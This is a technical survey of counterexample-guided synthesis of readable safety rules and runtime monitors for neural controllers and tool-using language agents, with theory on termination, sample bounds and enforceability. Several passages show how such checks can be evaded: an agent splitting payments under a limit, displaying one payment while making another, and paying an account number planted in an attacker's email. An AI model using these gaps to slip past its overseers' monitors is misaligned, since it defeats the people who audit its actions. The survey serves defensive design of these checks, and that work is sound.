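# Counterexample-guided synthesis of readable safety rules for learned agents

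## The propose, check and refine loop, and the rules it produces

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) constructs programs automatically. A proposer offers a candidate program, and a verifier looks for an input on which it gives the wrong result. If the verifier finds one, the proposer offers a new candidate that also handles that input, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no such input. Computer scientists developed CEGIS to fill in the low-level details of code such as encryption routines. The same loop can also produce rules of a line or two that permit or block a learned agent's actions. Several research groups now use CEGIS, or something close to it, hoping to get safety rules that are correct and that people can read.

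Learned agents come in two main forms. One is the neural controller, a trained network that turns observations into movements. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a package between buildings while the wind pushes it off course. The drone's network, called its neural policy, is trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that work. Designers can penalise unsafe actions during training, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the trained agent will never choose one.

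The other form is a language model that calls tools, meaning functions that act outside the conversation. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, note that such agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments. Unlike bad text, which a user can ignore, a mistaken payment has already left the account by the time anyone reads about it.

In both forms, the decisions come from a large number of numerical weights that nobody can check by reading. A written rule gives a safety engineer or compliance officer something definite to approve or dispute. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses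 in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Act does not require symbolic rules, but they are one way to give overseers something they can understand.

Formal methods do not automatically produce readable results. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual output of one well-established technique as a large lookup table that lists the allowed actions for every state. Such a table can be provably correct without showing a reader why it forbids a particular action.

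### The problem and the loop

Rules for agents consist of predicates joined by "and", "or" and "not". A predicate is a named yes-or-no test on an event or state, such as "the payee is known". A collection of these conditions that together permit or block an agent's actions is a rule set. To decide whether a rule is any good one also needs a target, a formal statement of what people want from it. The synthesis problem is then to find a rule P such that, for every case x, the target T holds:

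∃P ∀x: T(P, x)

The order of the two symbols at the front means that one fixed rule must work for all cases, which is hard because there are usually far too many cases to try. CEGIS instead works with a short list of cases, E, and adds to it only when necessary.

1. Start with E empty, or with one case picked at random.
2. The proposer looks for a rule that meets the target on every case in E. If the rule language contains no such rule, the loop stops and reports failure.
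3. The verifier searches the full range of cases for one on which the proposed rule fails.
4. If the verifier finds none, the loop stops and returns the rule.
5. If it finds one, that counterexample joins E, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Step 4 is ambiguous. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) gives the loop a general mathematical form and distinguishes two questions that a proposer can put to a verifier. The first is "is this candidate correct?", which the verifier answers with either yes or a counterexample. The second, weaker question is "do you have a counterexample?", and if the verifier returns none, its search may only have failed to find one. The paper models standard CEGIS with the weaker question because many working systems use verifiers that can find errors but cannot certify that there are none. A rule that comes out of the loop may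 therefore be proved for all cases, or it may only have passed tests on a sample. Whether and when the loop stops, and what it then guarantees, depend on further conditions.

### A payments agent, worked through

Consider, as a hypothetical example, an agent that pays invoices for a small firm. Its rules may use the three predicates "amount over 100", "payee known" and "user confirmed", which give eight possible kinds of request. The firm's accountant has labelled each kind "permit" or "block". These labels are the target, and the loop has to find a short rule that reproduces them.

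A rule can fail by blocking a payment that the accountant would permit (a false positive) or by allowing one that the accountant would block (a false negative). "Positive" here means that the rule blocked the payment. The proposer starts with no cases, so its first rule can be anything.

**Rule 1** permits every payment. The verifier returns an unconfirmed request to pay 250 to an unknown payee. The target is "block", so this is a false negative.

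**Rule 2** permits a request if the payee is known. This blocks the request for 250. The verifier then returns a user-confirmed request to pay 40 to a plumber the firm has never paid. The accountant would permit this request but the rule blocks it, so it is a false positive.

**Rule 3: permit if the payee is known or the user confirmed.** This rule classifies both earlier cases correctly. The verifier then returns another false negative, an unconfirmed request for 900 to a regular supplier.

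Rule 4 permits a payment if the user confirmed it, or if the payee is known and the amount is not over 100. The verifier checks all eight rows and finds no disagreement, so the loop stops.

| Over 100 | Payee known | User confirmed | Target | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | block | permit | block | block | block |
| no | no | yes | permit | permit | block | permit | permit |
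| no | yes | no | permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| no | yes | yes | permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| yes | no | no | block | permit | block | block | block |
| yes | no | yes | permit | permit | block | permit | permit |
| yes | yes | no | block | permit | permit | permit | block |
| yes | yes | yes | permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in a column of this table, each a different rule. Each counterexample fixes one row and so halves the number of rules that still fit, to 128, then 64, then 32. Only one of those 32 is right, so the final check has to cover all the rows. The shorter rule "permit if the user confirmed" is among the 32. A proposer that always tried the shortest rule first would have proposed it, received a counterexample (40 to a regular supplier, unconfirmed) and needed more rounds.

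Rule 3 is wrong on only one row. If the verifier had replayed last month's payments instead of going through the table, and nobody had asked for a large unconfirmed payment to a regular supplier that month, rule 3 would have passed. With only eight rows, the verifier should check every row rather than a sample. When the cases contain actual amounts, dates and names, a verifier can often use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings or other data can be satisfied and returns an example if it can. The verifier gives the solver the formula "the rule and the target disagree", and any solution is a counterexample.

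Rule 4 matches the target exactly, but under this rule an agent could still send 900 to the regular supplier in ten payments of 90. None of the three predicates takes earlier payments into account. A predicate that did would need access to the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, inputs and results. The loop also cannot detect a row that the accountant marked wrongly, because the accountant's marks are its only standard of correctness.

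Few firms will have a complete table to start from. *AutoSpec* (2026), a system for tool-using language agents, starts from safety rules that experts wrote before deployment and revises them against traces in which users and reviewers have marked individual actions as safe or unsafe. An unsafe action that the current rules allow counts as a counterexample, and so does a safe action that they block. This fits the loop, but the verifier becomes a set of human judgements about actions that happened to occur. Jha and Seshia observe that formal synthesis typically assumes correct labels, an assumption that machine learning researchers dropped long ago. It may not hold here, because a tired reviewer could approve a borderline tool call that is unsafe.

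### Where the loop came from

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced the loop in 2006, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, to help programmers write short but tricky code. The programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes in it, and a slow but obviously correct version of the same function. The synthesizer fills the holes so that the two agree on every input. One of their small examples isolates the rightmost zero in a string of bits. A programmer may remember that the fast trick has the form ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), but not the constants that belong in the ?? holes. Here ~ flips every bit, and & keeps only the 1s that two strings share. The synthesizer finds that the constants are 0 and 1.

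Logically, this is the same "there is a P such that for all x" problem, with the contents of the holes in place of the rule. Two solvers for Boolean formulas take turns. One searches for hole values that work on the inputs collected so far, and the other searches for an input on which those values fail. The largest test was a round of the AES encryption standard, where the holes contained 32,768 unknown bits. The loop took 655 iterations and about an hour, even though there were more than 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

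In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) calls the method CEGIS and proposes an explanation for why so few inputs are enough. His bounded observation hypothesis is that, for most sketches, a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases, so any candidate that handles those inputs will handle every other input too. He treats this as an empirical regularity and gives an exception. When the holes made up a complete lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers, the loop needed as many rounds as there were inputs, because each input revealed only one entry. This is mildly encouraging for readable rules, because a handful of awkward cases can pin down a rule with a simple structure, whereas a table without structure, which wouldn't be a readable rule anyway, has to be learned entry by entry.

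The loop resembles an older one used in verification. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents a method for checking hardware designs with too many states to search. The method merges states into a small abstract model and checks the property there. If the property holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the real design. If the check finds a counterexample, the method tests whether the real design can behave that way. The paper's example is a traffic light that should always return to red. If green and yellow are merged into a single state called "go", the abstract model can stay in "go" for ever, but the real light cannot. The counterexample is spurious, so the method splits the merged state and checks again. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, the method found a subtle error after three refinements.

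Solar-Lezama acknowledges an "intellectual debt" to this work and explains the correspondence: the short list E is an abstraction of the full set of inputs, and each counterexample refines it. Clarke and colleagues checked whether a finished design was correct, whereas CEGIS starts with a specification and searches for a design that meets it.

### Replacing the network, gating it, describing it

What a correct rule assures depends on what people then do with it.

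The rule can replace the network. Training still matters, since the network may have supplied the examples that produced the rule, but the agent now acts on the rule alone, so any proof about the rule is also a proof about the agent's decisions. No other use of the rule gives as strong a guarantee, though a claim about what happens in the world still needs a model of the world. However, Könighofer and colleagues describe symbolic methods as less capable than neural networks but able to give guarantees, and a rule short enough to read may fly a drone poorly. Replacement is hardly an option for a language agent, because a rule made of three predicates cannot handle tasks such as reading an invoice.

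The rule can instead gate the network's actions. A component that checks each proposed action at run time and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied shields to learning agents and identified their main appeal, which is that they work no matter how complicated the network is. A shield depends only on the inputs and outputs it monitors, a simplified model of the environment, and the safety specification. It can sit after the agent and replace unsafe choices, or before it and provide a list of safe actions to choose from.

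A useful shield has to check more than one step ahead. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, one cell on the map has only two available moves, and the wind can push the drone into a building on either one. Once the drone enters that cell it has no safe move left, so the shield must keep it out. The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of wind and buildings, and if the map leaves out a power line, the shield will not stop the drone from flying into it.

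A gate running rule 4 prevents the payments agent from making any payment the rule would block, provided that every payment passes through the gate and the predicates' values are correct. The gate does not ensure that the agent pays the right invoices, or any invoices at all. A gate that blocked every payment would satisfy a target that only forbade harm, so the accountant's table also marks the payments that should go through.

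The last possibility is that the rule only describes the network, which goes on acting as before. The usual measure of success here is fidelity, which is how often the rule and the network agree, but fidelity can mislead about safety. If a network in fact behaves like rule 3 and an analyst describes it with rule 4, the description is right for seven of the eight kinds of request, and agreement on ordinary traffic might be close to perfect. But the description is wrong about large unconfirmed payments. A description may well help an engineer find out what a network has learned, but it doesn't prevent the network from doing anything unsafe.

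These uses can also be combined. Rieder and colleagues let the network choose actions, use a shield to block unsafe ones, and describe the shield with small decision trees. In their driving example, the vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second explains that only braking is safe because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5, from which even braking could end in a collision. Because the shield keeps the vehicle safe and the trees only explain the shield, a mistake in a tree would mislead the reader but not endanger the vehicle.

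### What "auditable" can mean

People who want readable rules often say they want agents to be auditable. Published definitions mostly concern the system and its records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features that allow an AI system to be audited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during execution and afterwards. When people call a rule auditable, they tend to conflate three properties, and a rule can have some of them without the others.

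A person may be able to read a rule, meaning they understand each predicate and how the predicates fit together. Rule 4 is easy to read in this sense, unlike a lookup table with a million rows. A person may also be able to predict the rule's effect on a new request. Reading the rule helps with this but is not always enough. Fifty rules with exceptions and an order of priority can each be in plain English and still be too complicated together for anyone to work out how they treat a refund in a foreign currency. Finally, a person may be able to tell when the rule is wrong, which requires some idea of the right answer that does not come from the rule itself.

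Experimental evidence suggests that the last of these does not follow from the other two. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw predictive models that were identical in function but varied in the number of input features and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. Yet transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting for the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This result may not fully carry over to safety rules, since a three-predicate rule gives the reader much less to take in. It is still a good reason not to treat someone's ability to follow a rule as evidence that they would notice a mistake in it.

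Catching a wrong rule also depends on what the trace contains. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule needs a certain field and no relevant record contains it, nobody can determine from the trace whether the agent complied, however many other events it holds. For example, if the trace records "payment sent" without the payee, nobody can use it to check whether the payee was known.

Even a field that is present may not mean what it seems to. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window for one email, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out. But the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a person approving that recipient and that attachment, so the confirmation, though real, authorises nothing under the firm's written policy. The predicate "user confirmed" in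 rule 4 has the same weakness. If it is true whenever someone has clicked "OK" in the agent's own interface, the agent can show the user one payment and make another, and an auditor who understands the rule perfectly will find nothing wrong.

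## Theory: when the loop stops and what its result guarantees

Whether the loop stops depends largely on how many rules the proposer can choose from. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) requires each counterexample to rule out the current candidate ("progress") but no correct rule ("honesty"). If the proposer also offers only rules that fit every counterexample so far, it never offers the same rule twice. Each counterexample then removes at least one rule, so the loop must stop if the number of rules is finite. With N rules, one of them correct, it needs at most N − 1 counterexamples.

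For the payments agent, this gives a limit of 255 counterexamples. The true limit is eight, because each counterexample settles a new row of the table. The argument assumes that the proposer respects all earlier cases. A solver does by construction, but a language model may repeat an old error, and then the limit no longer holds.

N − 1 can be very large. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a bad case, illustrated here with 24 predicates. Suppose the target permits exactly one of the 2²⁴ possible combinations, and the proposer may only offer rules of that form. The verifier can answer each wrong rule with the one combination that the rule permits, which eliminates only that rule, so the loop may need 16,777,215 rounds. Adding "block everything" to the language would make the loop faster, because the proposer could offer it first. The only possible counterexample would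 then be the combination that the target permits, which identifies the target.

Angluin generalizes this trick into a strategy called majority vote. The proposer offers the rule that permits a case whenever more than half of the remaining candidates permit it. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so about log₂ N rounds are enough. In general the majority rule may lie outside the language and be unreadable, but for conjunctions, which are conditions joined only by "and", it is itself a conjunction. The proposer starts with all 48 conditions (each predicate true, and each predicate false), which no request can meet all at once, and deletes every condition that a wrongly blocked request violates. The first counterexample deletes 24 conditions and each later one deletes at least one more, so 25 counterexamples are always enough.

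The verifier can also reduce the number of rounds by picking counterexamples at random from a known distribution. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) shows that a proposer that stays within the language then needs at most log₂ N rounds on average. In the bad case above, that means at most 24 rounds on average instead of nearly 17 million.

### Languages with infinitely many rules

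If rules can contain amounts or dates, there may be infinitely many candidates. Suppose the language contains "permit every amount", which is the correct rule, and "permit if the amount is at most k" for every whole number k. A proposer that tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gets a counterexample each time and never reaches the correct rule.

Löding and colleagues' remedy is to rank the rules by complexity, so that only finitely many are at least as simple as any given rule, and always propose the simplest one that fits. This proposer reaches a correct rule in finite time if the language contains one. "Permit every amount" has no number in it, so it would come up early. Preferring short rules, which people want because they are easier to read, therefore also helps the loop stop.

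The remedy fails if the language contains no correct rule. If "permit every amount" is removed from the language and the target stays the same, any finite list of payments still fits some limit k, so the proposer keeps raising the limit forever and the loop never reports failure. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) proves that this can happen even with a perfect proposer, and *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) gives an example whose language contains only linear integer arithmetic. According to *Unrealizability Logic* (2022), whether a language contains a correct program is undecidable in general, even for programs without loops, but decidable when the data come from a finite domain. An engineer watching a long run may therefore be unable to tell whether the next round will succeed or the language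 contains no correct rule. A language built from a fixed list of yes-or-no predicates avoids this problem.

### Do better counterexamples help?

Jha and Seshia ask whether the kind of counterexample affects what the loop can learn from an infinite language. In their model, the proposer also receives a stream of cases that the target permits, and every such case eventually appears. A counterexample is a case that the candidate wrongly permits. The loop succeeds if, from some round onwards, the proposer always offers the correct rule. This definition doesn't require that anyone can tell when the loop has reached that round.

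Jha and Seshia (2014) prove in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop can learn exactly the same things from arbitrary counterexamples as from minimal ones, however much memory the proposer has. Minimal counterexamples look more useful because they lie near the boundary of the correct rule. In the paper's example of a rectangle with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the counterexamples nearest the centre, such as (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), mark the four sides, whereas an arbitrary one might be thousands of units away. But the proposer can use an arbitrary counterexample to find the smallest one. Suppose the candidate permits every payment and the verifier returns 700. The proposer can then submit "permit only 0", "permit only 1" and so on up to 700, and the first of these to fail is the smallest counterexample. This takes many extra queries, but the theorem concerns what the loop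 can learn eventually, not how fast.

Limits on the verifier do matter. A verifier that only tests payments up to 10,000 can't distinguish "permit every amount" from "permit every amount except 12,000". Jha and Seshia also study positive-bounded counterexamples, which must be smaller than some permitted case that has already appeared. This limit is meant to reflect engineers who simulate a system only for as long as its longest known good run.

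If the proposer has unbounded memory, this restriction can only reduce what the loop learns. Take the language of payment limits again, including "permit every amount", and let the true limit be 500. Every forbidden payment is larger than every permitted one, so the verifier can never return one. A proposer that offers "permit every amount" gets no correction. One that always offers the largest amount seen so far will arrive at 500, but if there were no limit it would never settle. With an unrestricted verifier a single counterexample decides between the two. (Jha and Seshia's own example leaves out "permit every amount", but the argument needs it. With limits alone, the stream of permitted payments would eventually reveal the answer.)

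With bounded memory, the proposer keeps its current candidate and a fixed amount of other information, but not the whole list of past cases. Jha and Seshia show that each kind of verifier then lets the loop learn some things that the other does not. The restricted verifier's advantage is that its answers depend on the largest permitted case seen so far, which the proposer may not have stored. In their example, every permitted number is either a power of two or three times a power of two, so 9, 27 and 81 are always forbidden. The proposer submits rules that permit only 9, then only 27, then only 81. The verifier returns each number as long as a larger permitted case has appeared. When it returns nothing, the proposer has an upper limit on every permitted case seen so far, and can retest the powers of two below that limit. An unrestricted verifier would always return 9, 27 and 81, so its answers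 would reveal no limit.

### How few counterexamples could be enough

The loop stops for any finite language, but how soon it stops is a separate question. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measures how many labelled cases a helpful teacher would need to identify a rule. Each rule has a smallest set of labelled cases that fits it and no other rule in the language. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets.

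For example, a conjunction over five predicates permits a payment if the payee is known, the user confirmed and the amount is not over 100. The other two predicates, "weekend" and "foreign currency", are irrelevant. The teacher proves this with two permitted payments, one on a weekday in local currency and one at a weekend in foreign currency. Three blocked payments, each the same as the first permitted payment except for one broken condition, prove that all three conditions are necessary. Goldman and Kearns show that this pattern, which takes five examples here, is optimal, and that a conjunction over 24 predicates never needs more than 25 examples.

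Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples the loop needs when the examples alone have to single out the rule. A loop whose verifier can certify a correct rule may need fewer. Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices, and the language contains "permit every invoice" together with 1,000 rules that each make an exception for one invoice. Establishing "permit every invoice" by examples alone takes all 1,000 invoices. But if the loop proposes that rule to a complete verifier, the verifier will either certify it or return the one exception. To certify the rule, the verifier must rule out an exception anywhere among the 1,000 invoices, which a verifier that only samples them does not do.

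Jha and Seshia show that finding the smallest set of counterexamples that eliminates every wrong rule is a form of the set cover problem and therefore NP-hard. No method can solve every instance quickly unless P = NP, which is still an open question. A simpler method is to pick the case that eliminates the most remaining rules each time, but this can use more cases than necessary. Suppose six wrong rules remain, and three cases are available that eliminate rules 1 to 3, rules 4 to 6, and rules 2 to 5. The first two cases would be enough, but the method starts with the third, which leaves rules 1 and 6 and so requires the other two cases as well. Goldman and Kearns point out that the number of cases this method uses is always within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. In practice, a few unnecessary counterexamples are acceptable.

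### What a completed proof covers

When the verifier proves a rule correct, it proves only that the rule, as expressed in a particular rule language, is correct with respect to a given target under a given model of the environment. People supply the language, the target and the model.

If the target is wrong, the loop can reject the right rule. Suppose the accountant marks one row "permit" by mistake. The verifier can return that row as a counterexample to the rule the accountant wanted, which breaks the honesty condition of Löding and colleagues. The loop then either finds no rule or ends with a valid proof of a bad one. A proof also applies only to the environment as modeled, and the model can omit something real, like the power line missing from the drone's map.

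The rule language determines what counts as a case. A proof about "payee known" treats the predicate as a true or false input and doesn't cover the code that looks up the payee. If the loop reports that no rule fits, this shows only that no allowed combination of the current predicates is enough, and adding another predicate might make a rule possible.

### Replacing the proof with a sample

Many agents have no formal model to prove anything about. For these agents, the verifier can test a rule on a sample of labelled cases, which can give a weaker, statistical guarantee. This guarantee concerns the rule's error rate, the probability that the rule and the target disagree on a case drawn in the same way as the sample. Let |H| be the number of rules in the language, e the highest acceptable error rate, and d the acceptable chance of being misled.

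1. A rule with an error rate above e agrees with the target on one random case with probability less than 1 − e.
2. It agrees on n independent cases with probability less than (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en).
3. The language contains at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all n cases is at most |H| exp(−en).
4. Setting this to be no more than d and taking logarithms gives

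n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

With a sample this large, any rule that fits all the cases has an error rate of at most e, with confidence 1 − d. This holds even though the proposer picked the rule because it fits them.

A conjunction over 24 predicates can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, which gives 3²⁴ rules, or about 282 billion. For 1% error at 95% confidence, n must be at least (26.37 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 2,940 cases. This number is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

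| What the proposer may choose | Number of rules | Cases for 1% error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed before sampling | 1 | 300 |
| Any conjunction over 24 predicates | 3²⁴ | about 2,940 |
| Any rule at all over 24 predicates | 2^(2²⁴) | about 1.16 billion |

The last figure makes no sense as a sample size, since there are only about 16.8 million combinations to check. Restricting the language makes rules easier to read and also makes a modest sample informative. The figure of 300 applies to an auditor who tests a finished rule on fresh cases. If the rule fails and the proposer uses those cases to revise it, they no longer count as fresh for testing the revised rule.

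Angluin shows how to run the whole loop this way. The verifier draws new cases for each candidate, and any disagreement becomes the counterexample. A bad rule could pass by luck in any round, so later rounds need larger samples to keep the total risk within the 5% allowance. If the first round uses half of that allowance, the second a quarter and so on, the first candidate must pass 369 cases and the tenth must pass 993. Because AutoSpec uses labelled traces as its verifier, it could offer at most a statistical guarantee like this.

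Even this guarantee requires independent cases, which agent logs rarely provide. Suppose 2,940 logged payments consist of 30 standing orders repeated 98 times each. The log contains only 30 distinct cases, and with n = 30 the bound guarantees only an error rate below 98%, which is too weak to be useful.

The bound also assumes that future requests will resemble the sample. An agent that keeps trying until a payment goes through will drift towards requests that its rules allow, and an attacker will submit those requests from the start. A rule that is wrong on 1% of last year's requests could therefore be wrong on most of next year's.

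### Rare rules that a sample misses

A program with a low error rate may still be wrong in the case that matters. Aguilar Martín (2026) studied this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, using programs that a language model wrote to simulate games. A planning algorithm used each program to choose its moves. A program was accepted if it reproduced every step of a sample of randomly played games. If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random games, the chance that it comes up in none of N independent games is exactly (1 − r)ᴺ.

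The main experiment used a chess-like game on a 5×5 board with an added tie-break that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive to the 100-move limit. The tie-break decided about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent planners. A sample of 40 random games has a 36% chance of containing no game decided by it. Aguilar Martín left the tie-break out of the written rules and had GPT-5.4-mini write the program 20 times. Nine programs passed the test, and in all nine cases the tie-break had not come up in the sample. Those nine scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, where an equal player would score about 50%. Other flaws in the programs caused some of that deficit. A hand-written version that lacked only the tie-break scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for the full rules, so the missing rule alone lowered the score by about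 9 percentage points.

A better proposer cannot fix this. Aguilar Martín proves that if the sample never reaches the tie-break, programs with and without it give identical outputs on every sampled step. The sample then contains no evidence for the correct program, so any preference for it has to come from the written specification or prior knowledge. A safety rule can need many more cases. If a dangerous kind of request turns up once in 10,000, a sample of 2,940 cases, which was enough for 1% error, has about a 75% chance of missing it. Seeing it at least once with 95% confidence takes nearly 30,000 cases.

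A follow-up by Aguilar Martín (2026), *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, found the same problem in simulated physical control. In one task, a wall blocks a cart's way to a large reward, and random driving seldom reaches the wall. A planner whose model lacked the wall drove the cart into it in every episode and lost nearly all of the attainable reward. Only about 2% of that planner's queries fell in the region where the sampling test was provably informative.

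The follow-up also calculates the effect of a separate acceptance sample. If 40 runs are used to write the program and another 40 to test it, the chance of missing an event with r = 2.5% falls from 36% with the first sample alone to about 13% with both. These figures still assume independent runs. Without independence, the chance of a miss is the product of the terms (1 − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the chance that run i contains the event given that all earlier runs missed it. That product can't be calculated from an overall frequency in logs alone.

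Payments differ greatly from games and carts, but failure arises under the same condition, when ordinary activity rarely reaches a case that a capable agent has a reason to seek out. A verifier should therefore check the cases the agent will reach. Aguilar Martín's first paper tests this on Beacon, a small game built for the purpose, using a deliberately faulty program. The program passed 2,000 random play-throughs with no mismatches in 8,156 checks, then lost every game. When one of the random play-throughs was replaced with one by a competent planner, four mismatches appeared and the test rejected the program. That planner already had the true rules, which a safety engineer may not have. A direct search for errors needed no such planner and found one after examining 17 states, although the search can grow exponentially in larger games.

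## Theory: what a symbolic rule can express and enforce

A synthesis loop can only return rules that its rule language can express, even if its proposer and verifier are perfect. Rule languages for agents can be roughly ordered so that each can express requirements that the earlier ones cannot. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts rules into those that check only the current action, those that relate it to earlier data, those with time limits, and those that depend on the meaning of text. The payments agent needs all four kinds and a fifth.

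### A ladder of rule languages

The simplest rules test a single action. Rule 4 is an example:

pay → confirmed ∨ (known ∧ ¬over100)

The arrow means "only if", and ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Suppose the accountant now wants an approval before every payment, and approvals arrive as separate events. The payment's own fields don't show whether an approval came first. A programmer could store that fact in a flag and call the flag a predicate, but then the program code tracks the history and a reader of the rule doesn't see it.

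Past-time temporal logic puts the history into the rule. With □ for "at every step" and ◆ for "at some earlier step", the requirement becomes

□(pay → ◆approved)

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules of this kind, such as requiring an agent to call an authentication tool before another tool. But under the payment formula, one approval for the plumber permits payments to everybody. The accountant could fix this by writing a separate formula for each payee, but not if new payees keep appearing.

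Temporal logic that quantifies over data closes the gap. Here ∀p means "for every payee p", so the approval and the payment have to name the same payee:

□∀p (pay(p) → ◆approved(p))

If "named by the user" replaces "approved", the agent may pay only payees from the user's own message. Kekatos and colleagues show why the payee's source matters with two runs of a banking agent in which the final call looks equally ordinary. In both runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to an account number that the lookup returned, and in the other it goes to a number that appears only in an attacker's email.

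These formulas only concern order, so a two-year-old approval counts as much as one from this morning. A time window fixes that:

□∀p (pay(p) → ◆[0, 24 h] approved(p))

Kekatos and colleagues tested a similar rule for data exports. Consent at hour 0 covered an export at hour 12 but not one at hour 48, and a new consent at hour 50 covered an export at hour 60. They wrote the logs themselves, so the test shows what the language can express, not how often such violations occur. If the language can also add up amounts within a window, the accountant can limit unconfirmed payments to 100 a day per payee, which stops the ten payments of 90 that rule 4 lets through. Temporal operators alone can't compute such totals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that basic past-time logic has no numeric aggregation.

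All the rules so far judge one run at a time. Suppose the agent tells a supplier whether to expect payment on Monday or Friday. The firm allows either day, but the choice must not depend on its confidential plan to drop the supplier. To check this, one has to compare two runs, t and t′:

∀t ∀t′: allowed_inputs(t) = allowed_inputs(t′) → reply(t) = reply(t′)

If two runs match in everything the agent is allowed to use, the agent must give the same reply in both. This requirement is a form of non-interference, the best-known hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a requirement on sets of runs.

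*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of a rule that requires an agent's runs to agree with each other. Any single run agrees with itself, so an agent that only ever produced that run would comply. Flagging the run would therefore be a false alarm for that agent.

They illustrate this with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. It offers slot 10 if the busy time is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Nine language models each judged the assistant's actions one by one in 30 trials. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 trials, close to its 1 in 30 in a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every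 time and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30 trials.

A language model may answer "Monday" in one run and "Friday" in another to the same input, which breaks the formula although nothing has leaked. The requirement must therefore be about the probabilities of the replies. For this reason, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for programs that call language models, offers only a probabilistic version of non-interference. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can settle whether the requirement holds with certainty for every possible agent. People must also decide which differences between replies matter. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6, their first analysis found a leak because the software had counted a difference in wording, although the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. After they corrected this, 80 scheduling episodes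 showed no leak.

The last rung concerns meaning. The accountant may want the agent's messages to suppliers to be honest, and can write

□∀m (send(m) → ¬deceives(m))

but this formula leaves all the work to the predicate "deceives". Whether "your payment is on its way" deceives a supplier depends on what the agent has been told and on how the supplier will understand the sentence. No pattern of tool calls defines that, and Kekatos and colleagues place such rules outside what their monitor can judge.

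### What a monitor can enforce

A language may be able to state a rule that no monitor can enforce. The simplest monitors watch a run and can only halt it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens". His argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees one run, so the rule must judge each run on its own. This excludes hyperproperties.
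2. The monitor can't see the future, so it can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later action will repair it.
3. The monitor must act after finitely many steps, so every bad run must go bad at some definite step.

The rule "No payment without an approval" meets these conditions, but "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" does not, because the agent might still pay no matter how long it has waited.

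Some safety properties are also unenforceable. "Pay each approved invoice within 24 hours" is a safety property because a violation is definite once the 24 hours have passed, but halting the agent does not stop the clock. Schneider points out that a limit counted in execution steps would be enforceable. Such a limit would not guarantee payment, however, because the monitor could halt the agent just before the last permitted step and leave the invoice unpaid. Similarly, halting a drone's network does not stop the wind from pushing the drone into a building.

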